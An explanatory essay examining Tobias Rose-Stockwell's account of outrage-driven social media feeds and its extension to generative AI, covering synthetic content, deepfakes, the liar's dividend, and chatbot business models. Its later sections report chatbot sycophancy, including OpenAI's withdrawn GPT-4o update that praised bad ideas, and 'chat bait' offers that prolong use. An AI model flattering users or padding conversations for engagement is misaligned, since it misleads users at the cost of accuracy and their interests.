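# Tobias Rose-Stockwell on generative AI and the flood of synthetic content

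## How Rose-Stockwell explains outrage on social media

Tobias Rose-Stockwell, whom the publisher Hachette Book Group describes as a writer, designer and media researcher, writes about how social media's design affects public argument. According to McBain (2023), in *The age of digital outrage*, his essay on Facebook's part in dividing American voters was a success on the blogging site Medium in late 2016, and he began working with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt in 2018. In *The Dark Psychology of Social Networks*, an essay for The Atlantic, Haidt and Rose-Stockwell (2019) argued that platforms had turned conversation into public performance and made anger contagious. Rose-Stockwell made the case at book length in *Outrage Machine* (Hachette UK, 2023), which went on sale in July 2023 with a foreword by Haidt. In July 2025 he announced an interview show, *Into the Machine*, which extends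 the same concerns to chatbots and other AI systems.

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees in a feed. Large platforms mostly build theirs for engagement optimization, which means maximizing measured user activity, such as clicks, replies or time spent. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023, Twitter's software predicted whether a user would engage with a given tweet in any of ten ways, including retweeting it, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video, whereas a recommender system can only select among existing items. Rose-Stockwell developed his theory around recommender systems and then extended it to generative AI, so weaknesses in the older argument carry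 over to the newer one.

### From an angry post to an angry feed

In Haidt and Rose-Stockwell's account, the first social networks gave people no way to spread outrage. Friendster, Myspace and Facebook appeared between 2002 and 2004 and let users polish a profile and keep up with friends. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell trace the change to a few small features. In 2009 Facebook added the Like button, its first public count of a post's popularity, and then began to order its News Feed by predicted engagement. Twitter added the Retweet button the same year. Until then, users had to copy and paste another person's words, which took a few seconds and a little thought. Facebook brought its Share button to smartphones in 2012. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation (2023), Rose-Stockwell reduced the list to one-click sharing, visible counts and the ranked feed.

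The loop begins with a post that provokes moral anger. Often the post is a clip or sentence cut from a longer exchange, without the parts that would have excused it. People who take offence share it with their own interpretation, and the next readers react to that interpretation. Rose-Stockwell calls this context creep. McBain illustrates it with an invented celebrity, Jim, who sends a rude tweet on a bad day. One crowd decides that Jim was aiming at a female colleague and must be a misogynist. Another replies that Jim has spoken of a drug addiction and that it is dangerous to pile onto somebody so vulnerable. This draws in people angry about the stigma of drug use, and by then the quarrel has little to do with the tweet.

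Anger draws replies and shares. The main evidence in the Atlantic essay is a 2017 study of half a million tweets by William Brady and other researchers at New York University, who found that each moral or emotional word increased a tweet's spread by 20 percent on average. In interviews in 2023, Rose-Stockwell gave the figure as 17 percent. In *Tobias Rose-Stockwell* (2023), an episode of the podcast The Unmistakable Creative, he imagined a driver who could post a plain remark about being stuck in traffic or add that the traffic is horrible, the mayor is a disgrace, and the driver is angry and disgusted. If the effect compounds, four such words at 17 percent each would nearly double the shares. The figure is less certain than he suggests, though. Milli and colleagues note that attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results and that the original study did not account for whom users had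 chosen to follow. Much of the pattern could have come from people who like heated accounts choosing to follow them.

The ranking software then shows the post to more people, because it predicts replies and counts angry ones like any others. Some of those people get angry too. Hardly anyone involved has a reason to stop. In a passage from the book that a reader copied to Goodreads' *Outrage Machine Quotes*, Rose-Stockwell observes that news sites earn advertising clicks by covering the row, platforms keep people in their feeds, and users who share the post gain followers.

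Last, people who post learn from their retweet counts. Rose-Stockwell's main example is Donald Trump, whose tweets before mid-2011 were ordinary celebrity notices that drew some 40 to 50 retweets each. Rose-Stockwell told The Unmistakable Creative that in June 2011 Trump tweeted that Barack Obama was a radical, got about a thousand retweets, and leaned further into that style over the following weeks. Rose-Stockwell calls this audience capture. The example is only one man's history, and it fits awkwardly into a theory about ranking, because Twitter in 2011 still listed tweets newest first, and the Retweet button and a visible count were enough to produce the effect.

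Rose-Stockwell partly concedes the point, telling the Human Rights Foundation that the dynamic "doesn't entirely come from the algorithm". People are naturally drawn to gossip and status, he said, and newspapers exploited that long before Facebook. How much ranking adds to what people and buttons would do anyway matters for the later argument about AI. If ranking adds little, it would not do much to promote the most provocative posts in a flood of easily made synthetic content.

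### What ranking adds

Milli and colleagues tried to measure this on real users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because each person rated both sets, the difference between them shows what the ranking contributed beyond that person's choice of accounts.

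The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 in each case, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17. These effects are small to moderate, but all are in the direction Rose-Stockwell would expect. Users also preferred the chronological political tweets, rating the ones the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower.

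The researchers also re-sorted the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, and the results make it harder to view users purely as victims. Anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before.

The audit recorded each feed at a single moment, and its volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It also cannot show whether such feeds permanently change anyone's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, led by Andrew Guess, in which ranking had no significant effect on people's dislike of political opponents over periods of up to three months. But that experiment could not detect the last step of Rose-Stockwell's loop. If ranking leads authors to write angrier posts,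 those posts appear in chronological feeds too, and a comparison between the two kinds of feed will understate how much anger ranking causes.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small simulated platform and had a language model play its 500 users, each with a persona drawn from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. Party camps formed in all five runs. On average, about 92 percent of ties were within a party, which is −0.84 on an index where −1 means that people follow only their own side. A tenth of the users held 75 to 80 percent of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

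Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these faults arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization, but their own setup does not fully support this. Half of every ten-post feed consisted of strangers' posts that the software picked for their popularity, a crude form of engagement ranking. The better test is a variant that showed strangers' posts newest first. Attention was spread more evenly in that variant, where the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users sorted themselves by party just as much, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an otherwise neutral feed.

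It is hard to know how far to trust simulated users, because a language model trained on a great deal of writing about partisan quarrels online may simply reproduce them. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn of built-in bias, although they got broadly the same results with two other models. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, offers some reassurance. When the team added news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users, engagement with news moved in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. That check covered only one treatment over 20 steps, so it is weak evidence that a simulation can predict who will follow whom after 10,000 steps. The team also found that moving news up the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it, which suggests that the order of posts matters.

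The audit measured what a person sees in ten posts, while the simulation measured who ends up following whom, so their results conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about whether a chronological feed favors extreme voices, and on that question the audit deserves more weight because its evidence comes from real people. Rose-Stockwell's claim that engagement ranking amplifies divisive posts beyond what users' own choices would bring them remains defensible. There is little support for the stronger claim that ranking created the camps and that switching it off would dissolve them. Neither team tested whether authors learn to write more angrily, which is the part of the loop that would make the damage grow over time. Rose-Stockwell's argument about AI can still build on the claim about amplification, but that is a more modest premise than the title *Outrage Machine* suggests.

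### The dark valley

Rose-Stockwell is nevertheless optimistic about the long run because of how societies have handled past technologies. He told Publishers Weekly in May 2023 that powerful technologies pass through a "dark valley", when a tool spreads widely while its harms stay hidden. In his account, moral panic marks the lowest point, after which society learns to manage the tool and reaches a higher plateau than the one it left. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Outrage Machine*, he applies this pattern to "most major technologies", from paved roads to nuclear power.

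Rose-Stockwell's oldest case is the printing press. In Denizen's *Taming the Outrage Machine with Tobias Rose-Stockwell*, a podcast from the time of the book's launch, he says the Catholic Church welcomed the press and used it to print indulgences, slips of paper that absolved the buyer of sins. Martin Luther then wrote 95 objections to the Church's conduct, which Rose-Stockwell compares to a furious Twitter thread. Printers who wanted something to sell reprinted them, the objections spread across Europe, and about a hundred years of civil war followed. This account attributes a lot to the press, given how many other quarrels Europe's princes had. Yet nobody would now give up books, and Rose-Stockwell also credits the press with the recovery, because people who owned enough texts to compare could cite sources and check one claim against another.

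The history of American newspapers shows more clearly how a recovery might work. In 1833 Benjamin Day began selling a New York paper for a penny, paid for it with advertising, and filled it with gruesome crime stories. Rivals copied the formula, and some invented stories. One reported that animals had escaped from the zoo, and New Yorkers went out with weapons to hunt them. But readers who had been fooled could buy a different paper the next week, and competitors had an incentive to expose fakes. Rose-Stockwell says that over some 70 years, the less reliable papers died out and reporting became a profession.

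He thinks this corrective is largely missing online, where a site can start up, publish falsehoods for a month and vanish without penalty. So the newspaper case supports hope only if somebody builds a substitute for the penalty that readers and rivals once imposed. Rose-Stockwell seems to accept this. Plough's review *Can Social Media Be Tamed?* (2024) notes his warning that the healthy last stage is not inevitable, and he has also said that social media's speed may make it different in kind from earlier media. In his theory, the climb out of the valley can take a century of war, so the theory offers little comfort to people living through the worst of it.

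### Statements on AI since 2023

Rose-Stockwell places AI at the entrance to the same valley. The list starts in May 2023 because a search found nothing he said about AI in 2022. It relies on his own episode descriptions for the two conversations with guests.

- 29 May 2023: Rose-Stockwell told Publishers Weekly that the cost of making deepfakes was approaching zero, and forecast that most people would soon be unable to tell machine-made media from human work.
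- July 2023: In *Outrage Machine* he wrote that algorithms, as far as anyone knows, have no understanding of what they create.
- 4 September 2023: On The Unmistakable Creative he described AI as a media technology, because it digests the body of human information into a new form, and urged people to recognize its harms before they become severe. His larger worry was still engagement algorithms, which he feared would make a shared reality feel like too much effort.
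- October 2023: The notes for The Jordan Harbinger Show include the point that the more people share online, the more powerful the algorithms and AI that hold their attention become. The wording is the show's.
- July 2025: In the launch post for his own show, *I'm launching a new show*, he predicted that the newest systems would be more influential, more intimate and more powerful than social media.
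- 18 September 2025: The first episode was a conversation with Haidt. Rose-Stockwell's description of it, in the episode list of *Into The Machine with Tobias Rose-Stockwell*, includes the worry that people who hand their writing and decisions to machines lose the capacity for original judgment. It does not separate his view from Haidt's.
- 31 October 2025: He interviewed Tristan Harris, founder of the Center for Humane Technology, about runaway AI, and wrote that he came away "a bit more hopeful". The Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2025) rebroadcast the conversation on 13 November. Harris's warnings in it are Harris's own.

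## Cheap fakes and the loss of shared truth

Rose-Stockwell makes his case about synthetic content mostly in conversation, chiefly in the May 2023 interview with Publishers Weekly and the October 2025 talk with Tristan Harris. Pieced together, it has four premises:

1. **Convincing fakes cost almost nothing to make.** Rose-Stockwell told Publishers Weekly that, with the price of deepfakes nearing zero, there would be a "step function increase" in their quantity and quality.
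2. **Most people cannot tell them from human work.** In the same interview he expected video, faces and text to reach that point "in the next year".
3. **Engagement ranking spreads whichever fakes provoke people most.** Rose-Stockwell says this in neither conversation. It is an inference from his account of outrage, and the argument needs it, because a fake that no feed promotes may reach nobody.
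4. **Once anything could be fake, people doubt genuine evidence too.** He only implies this. In the talk that the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast, he said that something is lost when people realize that any item in their feed could be generated, and he asked what that does to them.

Rose-Stockwell's last premise is that the public has already lost its "consensus reality", a common set of accepted facts from which a society can act together. He told Harris that it no longer exists as it did in their childhood, when the news reported a problem and people broadly agreed on what to do. He blames several things, mainly social media and its individualized feeds.

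### How cheap, and how much

The claim about cost is hard to dispute for text and still images, but less clearly true for video. OpenAI's Sora app let anyone turn a written prompt into a realistic clip, but Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the company was spending $15 million a day to make users' videos. The fakes were nearly free for users because OpenAI was paying. OpenAI has since ended that subsidy, though The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google carried on with their own video models.

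The best measurement of volume covers text on the open web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that the public archive Common Crawl took between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran every page through one AI detector and the English pages through a second. To correct for false alarms, they estimated how often the detectors wrongly flagged pages from before 2022, almost none of which were written by language models. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

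Most of this growth is on obscure sites. On the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, 27.5 percent of pages contained such text, compared with 11.6 percent on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two least connected groups of sites account for nearly four-fifths of the increase. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. If the dog-walking service used a chatbot to tidy up its price list, that page would count toward the 24 percent without misleading anyone. The figure also doesn't measure how many people read these pages.

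News sites show less of it. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. The audit detected AI use in about 9 percent of them, mostly at small local outlets. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stopped rising between early 2025 and early 2026. This is consistent with their own trend, because the AI share of all pages can still rise as new pages replace older ones written by people.

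Social media feeds matter more to Rose-Stockwell's argument, but the data on them are much worse. European Union law requires large platforms to file a notice each time they restrict a post. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts 153 million notices tagged as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026, about 118 million of them from Facebook. On Instagram, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), the tag appeared on 9.31 percent of notices from January 2025 to September 2026. But a platform that searches harder for AI material will file more notices, and the tag does not mean that a post was restricted for being synthetic. Older estimates vary enormously by site. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites estimates of roughly 40 percent for articles on Medium and Quora and under 0.5 percent for image posts on Reddit up to late 2023. There is a lot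 of synthetic content, but no good estimate of its share of an ordinary feed.

### Whether people can tell

Rose-Stockwell's one-year forecast came closest to being right for text. Jones and Bergen's *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* appeared in May 2024, a year after the interview. Participants chatted by text for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then said which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for actual humans. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a harder version, in which each judge chatted with a person and a model side by side and had to pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, but only 36 percent of the time without that instruction.

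With images, people still did a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?*, analyzed an online quiz in which about 12,500 players made some 287,000 judgments of whether a picture was real. They were right 62 percent of the time, doing best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Image generators have improved since, so accuracy is probably lower now.

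The one-year forecast was about right for short text exchanges but too early for realistic video, the medium that worried Rose-Stockwell most. OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and did not release the version with matching speech and sound until September 2025.

Spotting fakes in these tests is easier than in a feed in one way and harder in another. The players knew that some items were fake and were looking for flaws, unlike someone scrolling through a feed. But a quiz leaves out who posted a picture and whether anyone else reported the event. People outside a laboratory can check both, so they may still identify a fake that they can't spot by eye.

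### Which fakes spread

A calculation, which is not Rose-Stockwell's own, shows how a larger supply of posts would affect a ranked feed. Suppose that posts' power to provoke follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the software always puts the most provocative post on top. On average, the top post will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 posts, about 3.9 among 10,000, and about 4.4 among 100,000. Each tenfold increase in supply makes the top post more extreme, but by less than the one before.

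But a feed shows more than one post. The number of posts at least three standard deviations more provocative than the mean grows in proportion to the total, from one or two in 1,000 to thirteen or fourteen in 10,000. Increasing the number of posts tenfold makes the worst one somewhat worse and gives the software enough very provocative posts to fill a screen.

All this assumes that the new posts resemble the old ones. The effect shrinks if most of them are bland, like the dog-walker's page, and grows quickly if their makers aim for a reaction. Raising the average by half a standard deviation would more than quadruple the number of posts beyond the same three-deviation mark. So people's motives for making synthetic content may matter more than how much they make.

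Some people make these fakes for money. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes AI-made falsehoods on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and X. Facebook had more of them, but those on X spread more widely. According to the paper, teams with no political aim probably made at least some of the partisan material for income. It cites a BBC investigation that traced anti-immigration AI videos to people overseas. The paper's sample was small, but the business resembles the one Rose-Stockwell describes for outrage in general.

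Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) tested the spread of such posts more directly in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They compared AI-made posts with others in a set of 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, a scheme for adding corrections. The AI-made posts were more likely to go viral, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were also more often entertaining, more positive in tone and slightly less believable. These findings support the idea that synthetic falsehoods spread well, but not the idea that anger drives their spread. How much ranking contributed is also unknown, since users may simply have shared the posts themselves. No study has yet repeated the 2023 audit of Twitter with synthetic posts.

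### From false belief to general doubt

A fake can do harm by being believed, but it can also make people less sure of everything else, which is the harm in Rose-Stockwell's last premise. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, tested for both by showing 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw a deceptive clip, while others saw the full video, which reveals that an actor is supplying the voice. Few viewers of the deceptive clips believed that Obama had said the words, but more than a third were unsure, compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. A study of one video in one sitting can't show how long that lasts, or what years of such videos do.

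When people know that fakes are common, a person with something to hide can benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. These false denials won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when participants had watched the scandal on video.

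That result is awkward for Rose-Stockwell, because people kept trusting video even after a politician told them not to. But the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could generate a realistic clip by typing a sentence, and the reassuring half of their findings depends on video being hard to fake, so somebody should run them again. More broadly, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that most research on generative AI and belief concerns projected harms and relies on experiments that treat a single piece of content as the cause of an opinion. A slow loss of trust across a society would be hard to detect with that method.

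The claim that a consensus existed and that individualized feeds broke it has weaker support. Rose-Stockwell is remembering a period with few broadcasters, and his own history of the penny press describes a much earlier public that was easily misled. Personalization also seems unnecessary for people to split into camps, since simulated users did so even when they saw strangers' posts in chronological order. If the consensus was already weak, synthetic content has less of it to destroy, although it could still make consensus harder to rebuild.

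### The last human election, Sora and Vibes

In 2023 Rose-Stockwell also repeated Harris's remark that 2024 might be "the last human election". He told Publishers Weekly this meant that voters would afterwards find it too hard to tell politicians' real statements from generated falsehoods.

The 2024 elections gave little sign of this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They reported in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive, and judged that people could have made material similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms around the year's major elections. Both counts omit any fake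 so good that nobody noticed it, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low number. Still, a flood large enough to hide what the candidates were saying would have been hard to miss, so the remark was wrong about 2024.

Rose-Stockwell made his second dated claim in the talk with Harris. He said "we may have just passed a milestone" because, as of October 2025, nobody could tell whether anything they saw on social media was true, or had happened at all. He pointed to Vibes, Meta's new feed of AI-made video, and to OpenAI's new Sora app, which had been released on 30 September and was then first in Apple's App Store. He said people loved Sora mainly for making deepfakes of their friends. Taken literally, his claim goes too far because, as with the quizzes discussed earlier, a viewer who can't judge a clip by looking at it can often still check where it came from. It is much easier to defend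 the narrower claim that a realistic video no longer proves much by itself.

AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recounts how Sora users made outlandish videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers, and how OpenAI cracked down only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app, and the product was unavailable from 26 April, according to an update to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the team would work on simulations for robotics instead; the company did not give deepfakes as the reason. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that planned to sell it as a tool for film-makers, according to Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

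Vibes has survived. Meta brought it to Europe in November 2025 (*Bringing Vibes to Europe*, 2025), and eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reported in February that it was getting its own app. In late August 2026, Meta's help pages still explained how to remove a video from it. Neither product's fate is much evidence about the milestone, since people can post clips from either app elsewhere. Sora's closure does show that someone has to be willing to pay for a flood of free video.

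### Is production cost the bottleneck?

Kapoor and Narayanan had made the most serious objection to the flood argument well before those elections, in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce, but argued that getting it into people's feeds costs far more and that AI does not lower that cost. Their example is an AI-generated image from May 2023 that purported to show an explosion at the Pentagon and briefly moved the stock market. The image was poor, with fence bars that blurred into one another. An old photograph of a bombing would have worked too, as would a fake that a digital artist could make in ten minutes. The hoax worked because a blue check mark, which Twitter had begun to sell, made the account look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared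 the image.

Others think demand limits the effect of cheap fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that falsehoods were already plentiful and that most people see few of them, because the heavy consumers are a minority who seek them out. Adding to the supply does not make more people want them. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes people who half know that a clip is fake but enjoy it anyway because it fits their beliefs. More convincing fakes would change little for them.

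Rose-Stockwell's best reply on distribution is that recommender systems provide it for free, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They write that reach on platforms like TikTok depends on the content rather than on who made it, so if synthetic clips hold attention, the software will recommend more of them. They had already seen some with tens of millions of views. The finding that AI-made falsehoods on X spread widely from small accounts also fits this reply. A hoaxer with no followers can make a hundred versions of a clip and see which one the ranking promotes. But the same ranking will promote an old video with a false caption, which also costs nothing to make. AI adds the chance to try many versions, and nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

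Chatbots might bypass the feed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. These effects are large for political messages, and the models produced them without deepfakes. But the researchers had recruited people to talk politics with a machine. A campaign would have to find its own way to get voters into the conversation, so it would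 still face the distribution problem.

The objection is weakest against the claim about trust. A hoax must reach many people to deceive many people, but doubt can spread simply because people know that fakes are easy to make, and many learned this when Sora spent weeks at the top of the App Store. Doubt also does not depend on an appetite for falsehood, since a politician caught on camera can exploit it if supporters would prefer not to believe the video. If Rose-Stockwell rested his case on this, he could accept most of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about elections. He would then need evidence that people have begun to disbelieve genuine video, and the best experiments so far, now several years old, found that they had not.

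## Whether chatbots repeat the faults of social media feeds

Rose-Stockwell developed his theory of outrage for software that ranks other people's posts, which chatbots don't do. He has given reasons both to expect and to doubt that chatbots will do similar damage. In the July 2025 launch post for his show, he expected the newest systems to be "far more influential, more intimate, and more powerful than social media". That October, in the talk that the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast, he suggested to Tristan Harris that the business behind chatbots looked healthier than the one behind feeds. These views are compatible, since a tool can be more powerful than a feed and still have better incentives behind it, but how worrying that power is depends on whether the incentives really are better.

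### The two systems side by side

| | Recommender system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it optimizes | Predicted clicks, replies and viewing time | Predicting text at first, then giving answers that score well with raters and automatic graders |
| What it learns from | Records of what users did | Writing from the web and books, then people's ratings of answers |
| Where the content comes from | Other people's posts | The model writes it |
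| What it personalizes | The choice and order of posts | The reply itself, using the conversation and sometimes earlier ones |
| What outsiders can inspect | Many posts are public, but each user's feed is private | Anyone can question the model, but real conversations are private |

Chatbots lack much of the outrage loop found on social media. Normally only the user sees the reply, so no crowd reinterprets it or rewards angrier replies with retweets. Any harm is more likely to fall on one person at a time.

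The chatbot also collects information about that person more directly. People type their worries into it, whereas a recommender system has to infer them from what people linger on. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has treated this as a selling point, saying in May 2025 that people would want a system that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do" (Fortune, 2025). "More intimate" is therefore the easiest part of Rose-Stockwell's forecast to accept.

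Chatbots are in one respect easier for outsiders to study than feeds, because a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times. But the researcher learns little from this about what a lonely user hears after six months of conversation. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, criticizes commercial chatbots for lacking independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. It adds that even developers don't know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt.

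### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can develop even if nobody at the company cares about engagement. Developers first train a model to predict text, which lets it continue almost any passage but doesn't make it good at answering questions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This process doesn't use clicks or time spent, but people like being agreed with, so the reward model learns to favor agreement along with the other qualities they like.

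Training can turn raters' slight preference into a chatbot's strong habit. Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and that raters comparing the two choose the flattering one 55 percent of the time. In the textbook version of this training, the odds of the flattering answer are multiplied by (55/45)^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot flatters 88 percent of the time. Real systems also have rewards that counteract this, such as rewards for accuracy.

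In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that five leading chatbots were all sycophantic, and that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising plainly bad ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well on the company's standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

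Engagement ranking goes wrong in a similar way, by treating an immediate reaction as a sign of what is good for the user. The obvious remedy for feeds is to ask users what they want, but this may not work for chatbots, because asking people was part of the problem with GPT-4o. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, sorting tweets by users' stated wishes produced a calmer feed, though mostly by removing tweets from the other political side.

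### The dispute with Harris over business models

Harris had spent years blaming advertising for the faults of social media, and Rose-Stockwell applied that argument to chatbots. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, follows Harris on Twitter, and that ChatGPT looks as if it was made by someone who took Harris's advice, because it makes money from subscriptions and is designed to be useful. He asked what the companies are doing wrong if the business model is the main influence on a product. He introduced this as pushing back a little on a friend, so it may not be his settled view. He also told listeners that his wife works at Anthropic, which sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Claude.

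Harris called the objection "partially right" and agreed that subscriptions were good compared with the alternatives. But he thought the real incentive came from OpenAI's mission to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In his account, this requires market dominance, because heavy use brings in revenue and training data, impresses investors and attracts engineers, and the company puts the proceeds into the next model. OpenAI therefore wants people to use ChatGPT as much as possible, regardless of who pays for it.

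As evidence, Harris described what a writer in The Atlantic had called "chat bait", in which ChatGPT answers a question, offers to put the answer into a table, and then offers to turn the table into a diagram. Harris also argued that a disagreeable chatbot can't compete with an agreeable one, which encourages flattery, and that constant affirmation leads some users to a break with reality.

Rose-Stockwell has a point about the flat fee. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses the chatbot little is more profitable than one who uses it heavily. But a company may accept losses on heavy users in order to grow, as Harris suggests, and most of ChatGPT's users still paid nothing in October 2025.

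Harris's case is weaker on motive. He granted that the table might be exactly what the user needed, and a chatbot could learn to offer one simply because raters liked it. The GPT-4o episode supports his claim about flattery more than his explanation for it. OpenAI blamed a badly balanced reward and withdrew a version that its test users had liked, though bad publicity may have contributed to that decision.

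### Advertising in chatbots

Rose-Stockwell's premise about subscriptions went out of date about three months after the episode came out. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, testing began in the United States on 9 February 2026. Ads appear below replies for adults who use the Free plan or subscribe to Go, a cheap paid plan. The software chooses them based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalization on, past chats and saved memories. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system that works out what a user wants over several turns and then runs an ad auction.

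ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said that ads were bringing in money at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The lower rate is probably more typical and equals about 6 percent of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026, so ChatGPT still depends on ads far less than Facebook does.

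Still, if ads appear below replies, more replies mean more places to put them. OpenAI promises that it does not optimize for time spent and that ads do not influence answers. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, points out that nobody outside the company can verify the promise about answers. Anthropic, which pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept apart from the replies would create an incentive to make users' visits longer and more frequent. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and stands to gain from this argument, but Harris used to make the same argument about social media.

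Subscriptions give AI companies some incentive to avoid these faults. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that companies selling premium AI subscriptions will have to earn users' trust to keep them paying. This incentive protects free users only to the extent that a company worries about its reputation with everyone.

Meta's chatbot carries no ads, but Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI to choose posts, reels and ads on its platforms. Somebody who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and ads for boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other subjects to show ads, but the announcement makes no such promise about posts. Users can't opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize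 ads* (Nusca, 2025), although Zoltan notes that the practice does not extend to the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

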